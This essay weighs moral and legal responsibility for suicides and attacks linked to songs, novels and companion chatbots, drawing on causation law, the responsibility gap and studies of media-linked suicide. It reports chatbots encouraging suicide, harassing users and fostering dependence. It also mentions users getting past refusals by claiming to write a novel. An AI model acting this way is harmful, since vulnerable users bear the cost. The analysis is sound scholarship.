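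American courts have moved some way toward Feinberg. *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* (Long, 2019) describes tort law's long reluctance to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide. In 2025 Nevada's supreme court refused to treat a patient's suicide as an automatic bar to a malpractice claim. It held that a suicide breaks the causal chain only if it was not a foreseeable consequence of the negligence, according to the law blog post *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025). Defendants can still win under such a test. Tennessee's supreme court applied a similar one when a woman died by suicide in a man's home, and ruled that the suicide broke the chain because there was too little evidence that he could reasonably have foreseen it (Justia, *Cotten v. Wilson*, 2019).

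Criminal law is less settled. Binder and Chiesa (2019), in *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide*, report that most American jurisdictions now use foreseeability to decide whether one person caused a death through another's act. Applied consistently, this test would make many people who urge suicide guilty of homicide, but hardly any have been convicted. Binder and Chiesa knew of only one homicide conviction for words alone, that of a Massachusetts teenager who had urged her boyfriend to kill himself, mostly by text message.

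### When a choice is less than free

Glanville Williams, a legal scholar who defended Hart and Honoré's approach, held, like Moore, that only a responsible agent can break the causal chain. Williams also required that the later actor know fully what he is doing and not be acting under pressure or stress caused by the earlier person's conduct. Young people, people with psychosis, and people who are drunk, deceived or dependent may not meet these conditions.

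A young person's decision does less to break the causal chain, and this applies equally to records and chatbots. Gardner discusses an English case in which young offenders on a government-run outing vandalized some yachts. Because this was rather predictable from young offenders, a court might well hold the government department responsible for the damage even though the offenders chose to cause it.

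Psychosis and severe depression can also impair a decision, whatever the person has been reading or hearing. In 2008 the House of Lords let a widow claim compensation after her husband killed himself. He had become depressed after an accident for which his employer was responsible, and the judges held that his illness had impaired his capacity, so his death was not the voluntary, informed decision of an adult of sound mind. But a chatbot's reply might confirm or correct a delusion, which a record cannot do, even if a man with delusions takes its lyrics as a private message to him.

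If the person was intoxicated, it matters whether the speaker caused the impairment. Gardner notes that if the department had drugged or hypnotized the young offenders to make them aggressive, the law would treat them as its "innocent agents", little different from tools. Songs and chatbots don't make anyone drunk, but a victim's existing vulnerability does not remove liability, so McCollum's drinking problem would not by itself have protected the record company.

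Deception separates the two media more clearly. A chatbot can give a user false beliefs about his own friends or his prospects of recovery, and a user who acts on them is not acting on full information. A song can hardly do this, because it contains nothing about the individual listener. It's less clear that users are deceived about the chatbot itself. Someone may feel loved by a character while knowing that it is software, and Voinea and colleagues' make-believe account implies that this is true of many users.

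Du Bois-Pedain discusses a case that bears on both deception and dependence. A man pretended to love his victim, spent months secretly making him doubt his own sanity, and then encouraged him to do something dangerous in the hope that it would kill him. The Court of Appeal accepted that the victim's choice was uninformed because he did not know of this hope. Du Bois-Pedain finds that reasoning strained, since the victim knew exactly what he was doing. In her view, the long manipulation made the choice partly the other man's. Months of conversation with a chatbot could also wear down someone's confidence, but the comparison is much weaker if the chatbot, unlike the man, is not aiming at the person's death.

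Dependence alone fits awkwardly into the law. The House of Lords treated the hostel resident's choice to take a drug as free even though he was addicted to it, and du Bois-Pedain remarks that philosophers use just such an addict as their standard example of someone who is not free. If the judges were right, devotion to a singer or a chatbot would not come close to undermining a choice. It might do so on the philosophers' view, and it would then matter whether the product had created the dependence, as the Setzer complaint alleged.

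Most of these conditions can therefore affect a listener as much as a user, but only a responsive speaker can receive evidence of them during the exchange. Osbourne had finished the recordings long before the night McCollum died, so he could not have known what McCollum was feeling. He could at most have known that some of his listeners would be in distress, which was a safe assumption about any large young audience. Binder and Chiesa cite 2013 figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which 17% of teenagers had seriously considered suicide. A chatbot's user can type out his age, his diagnosis, how much he has drunk and what he intends to do that evening. In du Bois-Pedain's terms, this makes his reaction expectable of him in particular, rather than only of someone in the audience.

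The chatbot's advantage in information depends on what the user discloses. If someone hides their despair or lies about their age, as some people do, the chatbot has no better information than the record did. A chatbot may also receive a message without detecting the distress in it, and whether anyone at the company could have acted on the message is a separate question about the company.

### The user who opened the app

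A defender of chatbots can argue that a user's choices break the causal chain more clearly than a listener's do. A listener controls only whether a record plays, while a chatbot user opens the app, picks the character, decides at every turn what to talk about, and can stop at any moment. Much of what he reads is there because he asked for it. On this argument, if McCollum's choice relieved Osbourne of responsibility, a user's hundreds of choices should relieve a chatbot company even more.

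The best reply is that starting and steering a conversation are different from deciding to die. A man in crisis who phones a friend also starts the conversation, chooses the subject and can hang up. If the friend encourages him to go through with it, we would not clear the friend of responsibility just because the man made the call. People often start such conversations because they are undecided and want a response. Steering also shows where the user is heading, so the more he steers toward self-harm, the more foreseeable the harm becomes. His ability to stop depends on judgment and self-control, which illness, youth or drink may have weakened.

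This reply is strong when the user is a confused 14-year-old who says plainly that he is suicidal, but weak when the user is a competent adult who has already decided, meets several refusals, and gets what he wants by claiming to be writing a novel. The adult has deceived the chatbot and hidden the information that would have made his act foreseeable, so his decision breaks the causal chain about as well as it would if he had looked the information up in a library.

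### Suicide as a person's own choice

Binder and Chiesa set out a libertarian view on which suicide is not always a harm that somebody should have prevented, contrary to the argument so far. On this view, few choices are more basic to a person's autonomy than whether to go on living, and people need not measure the worth of their lives by how happy they expect to be. It follows that a competent person who chooses to die is not injured by the death, and someone who encouraged the choice wronged that person only if the encouragement impaired their autonomy. The health law scholar Susan Stefan, whom Binder and Chiesa cite, argues that emotional pain can be as unbearable as physical pain and that mental illness does not automatically remove the capacity to choose rationally.

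This view deserves more weight than it usually gets in arguments about chatbots. Treating every suicidal person as incompetent would ignore what many ill people say about their own lives and justify much interference with what they may read and discuss. But the view protects only competent choices, and there are reasons to doubt that many suicidal choices are competent. Binder and Chiesa note that hopelessness can be a symptom of depression, that people tend to give too much weight to present misery, and that they recover from disasters better than they expect. Zürcher (2022), in *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness*, says that a wish to die needs a high degree of justification because its consequences are so radical. A choice made at 14, or on a bad night after drinking, is unlikely to meet that standard.

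Binder and Chiesa suggest that a fractional approach could treat an autonomous decision to die as reducing another person's responsibility without removing it. They contrast the criminal law of causation, under which the dead person's decision either clears the defendant completely or has no bearing on guilt, with tort law, which often divides responsibility between the parties. A fractional approach fits the disputed cases better than treating the decision as a complete break in the causal chain, because many of the people in those cases were neither fully competent nor incapable of choosing.

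### Violence against other people

The libertarian argument does not apply when a user attacks someone else. The victim did not choose the harm, so nobody can defend the encouragement as respect for the victim's wishes, and the victim has a stronger complaint than someone who harmed himself. But the songwriter or chatbot company can also argue more strongly that someone else caused the harm, because the attacker is a wrongdoer in a way that a suicidal person is not. An adult who knowingly attacks another person is Hart and Honoré's clearest example of an intervening act.

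Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that someone who influences an attacker can be morally responsible for the attack even when the attacker acts freely. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, 80% confident that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does so. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing as if he had carried it out himself with the same chance of success. This does not reduce Omar's blame, because two people can each be fully to blame for one death.

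Stringer's plan depends on knowing Omar. If he had announced the same fact to strangers, he could not have expected any particular one of them to kill. In this respect he is more like a chatbot that has learned a user's grievances than like a songwriter. But he also intends the death, and Blomberg's claim that he is fully to blame depends on that intention. Blomberg thinks someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is less than fully to blame, so his argument would usually support at most partial blame for the maker of a song or chatbot.

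The law can also treat people like Stringer as accomplices. Someone who encourages a murder can be guilty as an accomplice without proof that the encouragement caused it. Suicide is no longer a crime, so encouraging it cannot make anyone an accomplice in the ordinary way. Binder and Chiesa report that only a few American statutes punish encouragement alone. Gardner notes that tort law doesn't distinguish accomplices from principals, so when a victim's family sues a company for compensation, the court must still decide whether the attacker's decision broke the causal chain.

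Whether the attacker's decision breaks the causal chain depends partly on his state of mind. Gardner says the young offenders would have been innocent agents if the department had tricked them into thinking they were supposed to vandalize the yachts. Similarly, if a chatbot's replies convinced a user that his neighbor was about to kill him, his decision to attack the neighbor would not be fully informed. A song could not do this, because it contains nothing about his neighbor. If the user already held the delusion, his illness would make his decision less of a break in the chain, whether he had used a chatbot or heard a song. However, only the chatbot could have received his description of the delusion before the attack.

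Under Hart and Honoré's test, an attacker who is sane, sober and not deceived breaks the causal chain, however warmly a chatbot encouraged him. Under Feinberg's test, the more predictable the attack was, the less likely it is to break the chain. Very few listeners or chatbot users attack anyone, so a songwriter would not normally expect an attack. An attack is much more predictable when a user has told a chatbot whom he plans to attack and when.

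## Foreseeability, control and who answers for the harm

Whether someone could have predicted a harm bears on blame as well as causation. In *(When) Are Authors Culpable for Causing Harm?* (2023), the philosopher Marcus Arvan asks when writers are to blame for what readers do with their work. A writer might have failed to guard against a harmful misreading, or taken precautions and published anyway, knowing that some readers would misuse the ideas. Arvan judges such cases using five legal concepts: liability, burden of proof, legal causation, mens rea (a guilty state of mind) and reasoning by precedent.

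Voinea and colleagues use Arvan's account of the duty of care, under which people must avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could reasonably foresee would contribute to harm. The duty is "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it.

If foreseeing harm only required knowing that some members of a large audience will be in distress, the author of almost any popular tragedy would be at fault. She usually isn't, because she can't tell which reader is at risk and can take few precautions short of not writing the work. She could add a content warning, but Voinea and colleagues cite evidence that such warnings sometimes fail and may make readers more anxious. Once the book is out, she can change it only by publishing a revised edition.

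### Novels, games and chatbots

Voinea and colleagues extend this duty to game developers and chatbot companies. They use the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe, which compares a novel to the props in a children's game, such as a cup that stands for a stethoscope. The novel determines what is true in the story, so a reader of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* who denies that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy has stopped playing along. People can have real feelings about things they know are invented, as when a horror film about snakes frightens someone who doesn't believe there is a snake nearby. A chatbot's messages could move a user in the same way, even if she knows software wrote them.

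Chatbot users also help to write the fiction. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who told ChatGPT what kind of boyfriend to play. The software then added, on its own, that he had two other lovers. She said she didn't believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were.

The comparison of the three media has four dimensions:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
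| Creator's control | Complete over the text, very little after publication | Sets the rules and can update the game | Sets the initial personality and limits, and can change both later |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each exchange |
| Engagement | The reader interprets | The player acts within rules | The user helps to write it |
| Structure | Separate sittings | Separate or continuous | Can be continuous |

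A chatbot company chooses far less of what its audience reads than a novelist does, but Voinea and colleagues argue that it bears more responsibility for harm, because it can learn about harm and act on what it learns. Some game developers already do this to a degree. Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, analyzed players' behavior to identify abuse and intervene automatically. A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations as they happen, interrupt them, and update the product for everyone. When the makers of the companion app Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, they cut back its erotic role-play.

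A second argument concerns design. Voinea and colleagues call chatbots "leaky" fiction because companies build them in ways that blur the line between the story and the user's life. A message such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" draws on the obligations people feel toward friends, and is likely to bring the user back more often. Companies profit from that attachment, and they can foresee that some users, especially children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments, will find it hard to keep the fiction separate from real life.

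Voinea and colleagues ask companies to take reasonable steps, such as testing, clearer reminders that the character is fictional, and protections for minors. They don't expect companies to foresee everything, because automated monitoring misreads sarcasm and idioms, and some harms arise from circumstances nobody could have anticipated. But they think a company may have to withdraw the product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts.

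### More blame or more causation?

Foreseeability and control are facts about the maker, so they don't show that a chatbot's words affect people more than a novel's do. Suppose two companies run the same chatbot, and it sends identical messages to two people in the same condition, who both die. One company screens conversations but ignored an alert, while the other has no screening. On any measure, the messages contributed equally to the two deaths, even if the companies are not equally to blame.

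However, control makes another kind of cause possible. If the first company could have saved the user by interrupting the conversation, its failure to do so was a but-for cause of the death, in addition to the messages. Osbourne had no such opportunity, because he couldn't stop a record playing in someone else's house. The argument about design also includes the causal claim that blurring fiction and reality makes users easier to influence. A philosophical comparison of media can make this claim plausible, but establishing it requires evidence about users.

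The argument about design is also in tension with the make-believe account, which holds that users generally know they are talking to software. Voinea and colleagues also say that some users lose track of this, and that this is part of why the design is blameworthy. Both claims can be true of different people, or of one person at different times. But a user who sincerely believes that a conscious being loves him is not pretending, and he is closer to being deceived than to reading a novel. If such users are among those at greatest risk, the make-believe account fits worst in the cases that matter most.

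The idea of make-believe also fits poorly when people want information. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a symptom is dangerous wants a true answer, and a false one misleads them much as a faulty medical handbook would. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that people may treat a system as a collaborator and defer to its "judgments", which can obscure who is responsible. The case against the company doesn't depend on make-believe, because a company can foresee and correct bad medical answers either way.

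### The company that chooses not to look

Voinea and colleagues argue that a company can anticipate some risks without reading users' conversations, so if monitoring creates duties, a company may not avoid them by choosing not to monitor. It can predict from a chatbot's design that some users will become attached to it, even if it can't know which ones. Now that the press has reported several deaths, no maker of companion chatbots can plausibly claim that this kind of harm was unimaginable.

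The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) distinguishes three views about people who do wrong because of ignorance that was their own fault. On the conservative view such ignorance is no excuse, on the moderate view it is a partial excuse, and on the liberal view it is a full one. Even on the liberal view, the person is still open to blame for becoming ignorant. So a company that switched off monitoring to avoid learning about users in danger would be to blame on all three views. But on the liberal view it would be to blame only for switching off the monitoring, and no more so if a user later died.

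All this assumes that the developer should have monitored conversations, which may not be true. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a company's employees to read, so privacy is a reason to limit monitoring. Some developers also release models for people to download and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor or update those copies, so after release it is in much the same position as a novelist, although it could have tested the model beforehand. The extra responsibility that Voinea and colleagues describe therefore comes from running a chatbot as a service, and may not apply to a chatbot that nobody runs that way.

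*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides some evidence about how people judge a developer that doesn't test what its AI system can do. Participants in the UK and US read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the developer knew from its tests that the system could do this and released it anyway. In another, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants' ratings of how much the developer caused the loss, and how much it was to blame, did not differ significantly between the versions. But the user had ordered the hacking in the first version and had only asked for money in the second, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the developer's ignorance.

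### Failing to respond

A book can't detect that a reader is in crisis, so it can't be faulted for not responding. A chatbot receives the user's words, and its maker can build it to recognize signs of danger and then change its replies, suggest a helpline or alert a person. The software can do this without understanding despair. If the maker could have provided such a response and didn't, it needs to explain why.

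The absence also affects whether we say the chatbot harmed anyone. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) measures harm against the same two alternatives that arise in Setzer's case, no companion and a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a chatbot comforts a lonely man for months and then responds badly when he is suicidal. He might be better off than if he had never used it but worse off than with a better design, and by the second comparison the chatbot harmed him. That comparison sets a high standard, because almost any product could have been better. A company is to blame only if it could reasonably have been expected to build the better version.

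The case for blaming a company becomes stronger after someone has warned it. In *Chatbots and Agency* (2025), Raicu describes a man who told a companion chatbot, as an experiment, that he was thinking of suicide. The chatbot supported the idea. When he reported this, a customer service representative replied that the company didn't want "to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", though it also cared about suicide awareness. Nobody was hurt, but from then on the company could not call such replies unforeseeable. A songwriter can also receive a warning, but can respond only by changing or withdrawing the song for everyone.

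Another representative of the company told a journalist that refusing all conversation about sensitive topics also has severe consequences. The company had an interest in saying this, but some users agree that safeguards can hurt. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, and the harms these users described included safety mechanisms that stigmatized the people they were supposed to protect. A company that cuts off every despairing user may therefore fail in its duty of care as much as one that ignores them all.

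### The responsibility gap

No one at a chatbot company chooses the words a user reads, so perhaps no one is responsible for them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave an early and influential version of this argument, about machines that learn, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

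With an ordinary product, the maker hands control to the user by specifying how the product will behave. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close this gap.

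However, Matthias noted an exception. In another of his examples, a learning elevator strands an executive, who misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular failure, but Matthias says in a footnote that it might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. The case against chatbot companies widens this exception. A company can be responsible for releasing and continuing to run a product that is likely to produce harmful sentences, even if it could not predict the exact words. It also has more control than the maker of the robot pet, because it can change the chatbot at any time when it runs on the company's own servers.

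The philosopher John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues, in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), that they can sometimes be good. If doctors must decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator, leaving the choice to a machine could spare them guilt over a decision with no right answer. Matthias replied that this would be worse than rolling dice, because the machine's choice would reflect hidden values. Even if Danaher is right about ventilators, his argument has little force when a chatbot encourages a suicide, because its maker was not choosing between two equally bad options.

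*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) explains that later writers have divided the responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The culpability gap may be real for chatbots, since there may be nobody guilty of writing a particular sentence. The others are easier to close, because a company can explain its design to a bereaved family, answer to regulators, and assign staff to prevent further cases.

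Companies may also widen the gap themselves. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes firms that market chatbots as "therapeutic" or "clinical-grade" without accepting the corresponding regulation, then rely on disclaimers when someone is harmed. Character.AI told its users that "everything Characters say is made up". Such a notice may help users remember that they are talking to software, but it doesn't make harm less foreseeable to the company.

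### The machine, the user and the parents

The philosopher David Gunkel lists three responses to the responsibility gap. The first is to treat machines as tools whose makers and users must answer for them. The second is to consider whether machines could carry some moral responsibility themselves, and the third is to spread responsibility across a network of people and machines.

Most philosophers who write on the subject deny that today's chatbots are moral agents. According to Matthias, holding someone responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that resentment or praise toward her is fitting. A chatbot can write an apology or an explanation, but that doesn't show that it had intentions to explain. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that these systems produce caring language because they have learned its statistical structure, with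 no corresponding inner state. The literature review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reports that some authors think such a system can't be fully responsible because it lacks consciousness.

Consciousness can't be the whole explanation, because we hold companies responsible and they aren't conscious either. But a company contains people who can understand a complaint, change a policy and pay compensation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that it would be useful to have ways to hold an AI system itself accountable when its owner has died or is concealed by shell companies. This proposal is practical and doesn't require the machine to deserve blame. It hardly applies to the chatbots in dispute, because their owners are well known.

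Users bear some responsibility too, most clearly when a competent adult tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. But Eom and colleagues argue that, for AI companions, responsibility "runs inversely to control". The company decides how a companion behaves and whether it continues to exist, while users must limit their own use and cope when something goes wrong. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 volunteers from online communities devoted to AI companions, who may not be typical. The interviews show how the burden can fall on users, but not how much blame a user deserves after a death.

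Parents may be at fault if they knew a child was in danger and did nothing, but a chatbot makes it harder for them to know. A mother worried about an album can play it and hear what her son hears. If she tries his chatbot, she will have a different conversation from his, and she can learn what it told him only by reading his messages. The company is therefore better placed than the parent to foresee some of the harm that a parent could have foreseen with a record.

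### How people divide the blame

Several recent studies measured how members of the public divide blame after an AI system contributes to harm. The results suggest how jurors might react, but they can't establish who deserves the blame, and none of the studies described here compared a chatbot with a song or novel.

DOAR (2026), an American litigation consultancy, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service. Two-thirds said that companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. Older people were more likely to say so, and people familiar with AI were less likely. However, the question assumes that the chatbot played a role, which is often the main point in dispute. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* warns that people feel an almost desperate need to blame something after a suicide, and that the blame has moved from cyberbullying to social media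 and now to AI. Some of the support for liability in the survey may reflect that need.

People judging a specific case often blame the AI as well as the company. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) gave 298 people a story about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service, where the helper was either an AI system or a man on a helpline. Participants did not blame the AI significantly more or less than the man. When the man was uncaring, they blamed him more than the person who ran his training, but they blamed the AI and its developer about equally however the AI behaved. They seem to have linked a developer more closely to its AI's conduct than a trainer to an employee's.

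Participants also assigned blame according to how the helper responded to the patient. They assigned the most when it was uncaring, the least when it calmed her, and an amount in between when it followed a fixed script. Qiao and colleagues did not ask how much the patient was to blame, because the subject was so sensitive, but some participants mentioned her own action anyway. They did so in about 24% of explanations when the helper had calmed her, but in only 4% when it had been uncaring.

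Whether people blame the AI or its user more can depend on what the user asked for. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story had only asked the AI to make money, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 on average and the user's at 50. When he had told it to hack the accounts, they rated the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87. Adding a developer to the story lowered ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. By analogy, people might blame a chatbot more if a user came to it for comfort than if he demanded harmful content, though theft from a bank is very different from suicide.

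Courts cannot assign fault to software, so jurors who blame a chatbot must assign that blame elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted business data. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

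Three participants had started with the same division in one case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that ran the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first gave the AI's entire share to the company. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion, which gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

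Of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least some of its fault to the victim or the user. Many of these raised all the other shares in proportion, as the second participant did. But in 26 of the 95 responses where Nguyen and colleagues could make the calculation, the victim or user received more than a proportional share. None of the cases involved suicide. In a suicide case, the user and the victim would be the same person, so if jurors behaved the same way, any blame moved away from the company would fall on the person who had died.

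## Population studies of suicide after news, fiction, songs and books

Researchers can look for harm from fixed works without relying on the details of any one death. They can count suicides before and after a work or news story appears and see whether the number rises.

The most famous example, Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, is also one of the least certain. Its hero kills himself because he cannot marry the woman he loves. The novel became a bestseller across Europe. Readers copied the hero's blue coat and yellow waistcoat, and people said that some copied his suicide. Goethe later wrote that friends had thought they must turn poetry into reality, and that this had spread from a few people to the general public. Authorities in Leipzig, Copenhagen and parts of Italy banned the book.

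Nobody knows how many deaths followed, because there are no reliable suicide statistics for the period. Old German-language newspapers often mention a "Werther epidemic", but very few of their reports describe a particular death. Those that do usually attribute it to the novel because a copy lay near the body or a note mentioned it. A 17-year-old in Kiel asked in 1777 to be buried like Werther. Such details show that the person knew the book, but they don't show that it caused the death, because an unhappy person may seek out an unhappy story. One often-repeated case from Munich turned out to be false. In 1783, a writer describing Leipzig scoffed that not one young man had yet died for his Lotte, the woman in the novel.

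The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1897 that a suicide might lead a few people nearby to imitate it but would not affect a country's suicide rate. He also argued that the imitators would have killed themselves later anyway.

### Phillips and the front page

Few people tested Durkheim's view until the American sociologist David Phillips compared newspapers with death statistics. In *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, Phillips (1974) listed the suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. He compared the number of suicides in the United States in the month of each story with the average for the same month one year earlier and one year later. If the story ran after the 23rd, he used the following month.

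Phillips illustrated the method with Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader whose suicide was in the news at the start of November 1965. There were 1,710 suicides that month, compared with 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966. The average of the other two Novembers is 1,652, so there were 58 more suicides than expected. Comparing the same month each year removes seasonal effects, and averaging the years on either side removes a steady upward or downward trend.

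A gap of 58 in one month could easily arise by chance, so the argument depends on all the stories together. Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 comparisons. If the stories had no effect, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than one time in a thousand. In the month of each story and the month after, Phillips counted 2,034 excess deaths, or about 58 for each of 35 stories. He named the rise the Werther effect.

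Phillips also checked whether the deaths followed the publicity in time and place. For stories that ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the excess suicides occurred in that month. For stories in the second half, 47% did, and the rest occurred in the next month. The longer a story stayed on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, the larger the excess. In Britain, suicides rose by an average of 13.5% after the two stories that reached the front page of the *Daily Mirror*, but fell by 2.7% after American stories that did not.

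He considered whether grief could explain the rise. Presidents are better known and more widely mourned than most of the people on his list, yet suicides rose after five of eight presidential deaths and fell after three, which is close to what chance would produce. An existing wave of suicides was also an unlikely explanation, because the numbers rose after the stories, not before.

Comparing the year of a story with the years on either side does not remove the effect of a recession that happened to fall in that year. When later work extended the data to 1977 and accounted for unemployment and war, the link between front-page suicide stories in general and the national suicide rate was no longer significant.

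### Forecasting the deaths that would have happened

Most recent studies use an interrupted time series. Researchers count deaths over many months or years before an event and fit a model to the long-term trend, the seasons and the tendency of one month to resemble the last. They then use the model to forecast how many deaths would have followed without the event, and compare this forecast with the actual count. The forecast has a margin of error, and a count inside that margin could be due to chance.

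Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, applied this method to the death of the American actor Robin Williams in August 2014. Their model, fitted to monthly suicides from January 2000 to July 2014, forecast 1,949 suicides in England and Wales for the rest of the year. The actual number was 2,051, about 5% more but within the margin of error, so they reported no significant increase. Similar studies in the United States, Canada and Australia had found rises of about 10% after the same death.

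Pitman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including that Williams was less popular in Britain, but had no direct evidence for any of them. The result doesn't show that the British effect was zero, because a true rise of 5% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation over five months.

### News reports

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, can detect smaller effects. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, reviewed 31 studies from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. For their main result, they pooled the 14 better studies of celebrity suicides. The suicide rate after the reports was 13% higher than expected without them (a rate ratio of 1.13), typically over about four weeks. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with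 the data, was 1.08 to 1.18.

The rise in suicides was larger after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of other celebrities (8%). When the reports said how the celebrity had died, suicides by the same method rose by 30%. This suggests that coverage can affect both whether vulnerable people attempt suicide and which method they use.

For ordinary reporting on suicide, which includes deaths of unknown people and general discussion, the ratio was 1.002, with an interval of 0.997 to 1.008. This can't be compared directly with the celebrity figure, because it is the ratio for each additional article, usually measured over a day or so, while the celebrity figure compares a whole burst of coverage with none. If the 1.002 were real and each article multiplied the risk by the same amount, 50 more articles would raise the risk by about 10%, but the data don't establish that such an effect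 exists.

The ratio of 1.13 may be somewhat too high. Small studies with weak or null results seemed to be missing from the published literature, and three of the 14 studies concerned the same death, that of Robin Williams. Keeping only the best of those three lowered the ratio to 1.10, as did adding the weaker studies excluded from the main analysis. Results also varied widely between studies, so 13% is an average across very different deaths and countries, and the increase after any particular death could be larger or smaller.

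Counting studies by their findings gives a less consistent picture than pooling them. Of the 98 original studies of news and fiction reviewed in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021), 69 reported a harmful effect, 16 none, 4 a protective one and 9 mixed results. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 55 studies of real suicides in the news, in which only 36% found a rise. Such counts give a small, crude study the same weight as a large, careful one, and they don't measure the size of the effect.

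What a story says about suicide may matter more than the fact that it is about suicide. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides after a story of someone who survives a suicidal crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys talk him out of it. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, sorted 6,367 articles that appeared in the Toronto area between 2011 and 2014. They classed 2,882 as potentially harmful because they described a celebrity's suicide or said how someone else had died. They classed another 355 as potentially protective because they offered help or hope and described no suicidal act. Over the next four weeks, suicides in the city tended to rise or level off after the harmful articles and fall after the protective ones, with little change after the rest.

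This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Hawley and colleagues treated each article as a separate event, but an average week had about 14 harmful articles and nearly two protective ones, so the same deaths often followed articles of both kinds. Randomized trials give the Papageno effect firmer support, but they typically measure suicidal thoughts, and a change in those may not change the number of deaths.

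### Films and television series

News reports describe real people, but chatbots are usually compared to fiction or songs, and the evidence on fiction is much thinner. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) found only six usable studies of deaths, all about film or television. They judged four to have serious methodological problems. The other two gave a combined rate ratio of 1.18 (interval 1.09 to 1.27).

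Both of those studies looked at Netflix's *13 Reasons Why* (2017), a series about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl. One used American data and the other Canadian, and both focused on young people, the show's main audience. Suicide-prevention organizations had criticized the series for presenting help as useless and suicide as a way to affect other people, and Netflix later removed the suicide scene. The 18% figure is therefore evidence about one unusually harmful story, not about fiction in general.

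Adding the four weaker studies left the ratio at 1.18 but widened the interval to between 1.00 and 1.40, so the result no longer clearly differed from no effect. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies showing no effect to go unpublished. Members of their team had led both *13 Reasons Why* studies, so the review was not independent of the research it assessed.

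A 2019 meta-analysis by Christopher Ferguson concluded that suicide in fiction has no effect on suicidal behavior. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that he combined laboratory experiments with population studies, mixed deaths with symptoms of depression, and left out several important studies. These are good reasons to doubt his average. But he and his critics could both be partly right if most fictional suicides have little effect and a few do harm.

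Older television studies conflict in the same way. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) compared the two weeks before and after four films shown in the fall and winter of 1984–85. In the New York area, teenage suicide attempts rose from an average of 14 to 22, and there were more teenage suicides than predicted after three of the films. A study of three television films, two of which were among those four, found no association in national figures. A local rise may not show up in a national total, but it could also be a coincidence, and eight extra attempts per film is a small number.

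### Logic's song

The best population study of a song concerns one meant to prevent suicide. In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the phone number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. In it, a caller tells a counselor that he doesn't want to live, and comes through the crisis. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021, *BMJ*) used the volume of Twitter posts to find the days when the public paid the most attention to the song. They identified 34 days, linked to the song's release and Logic's performances at two televised awards shows.

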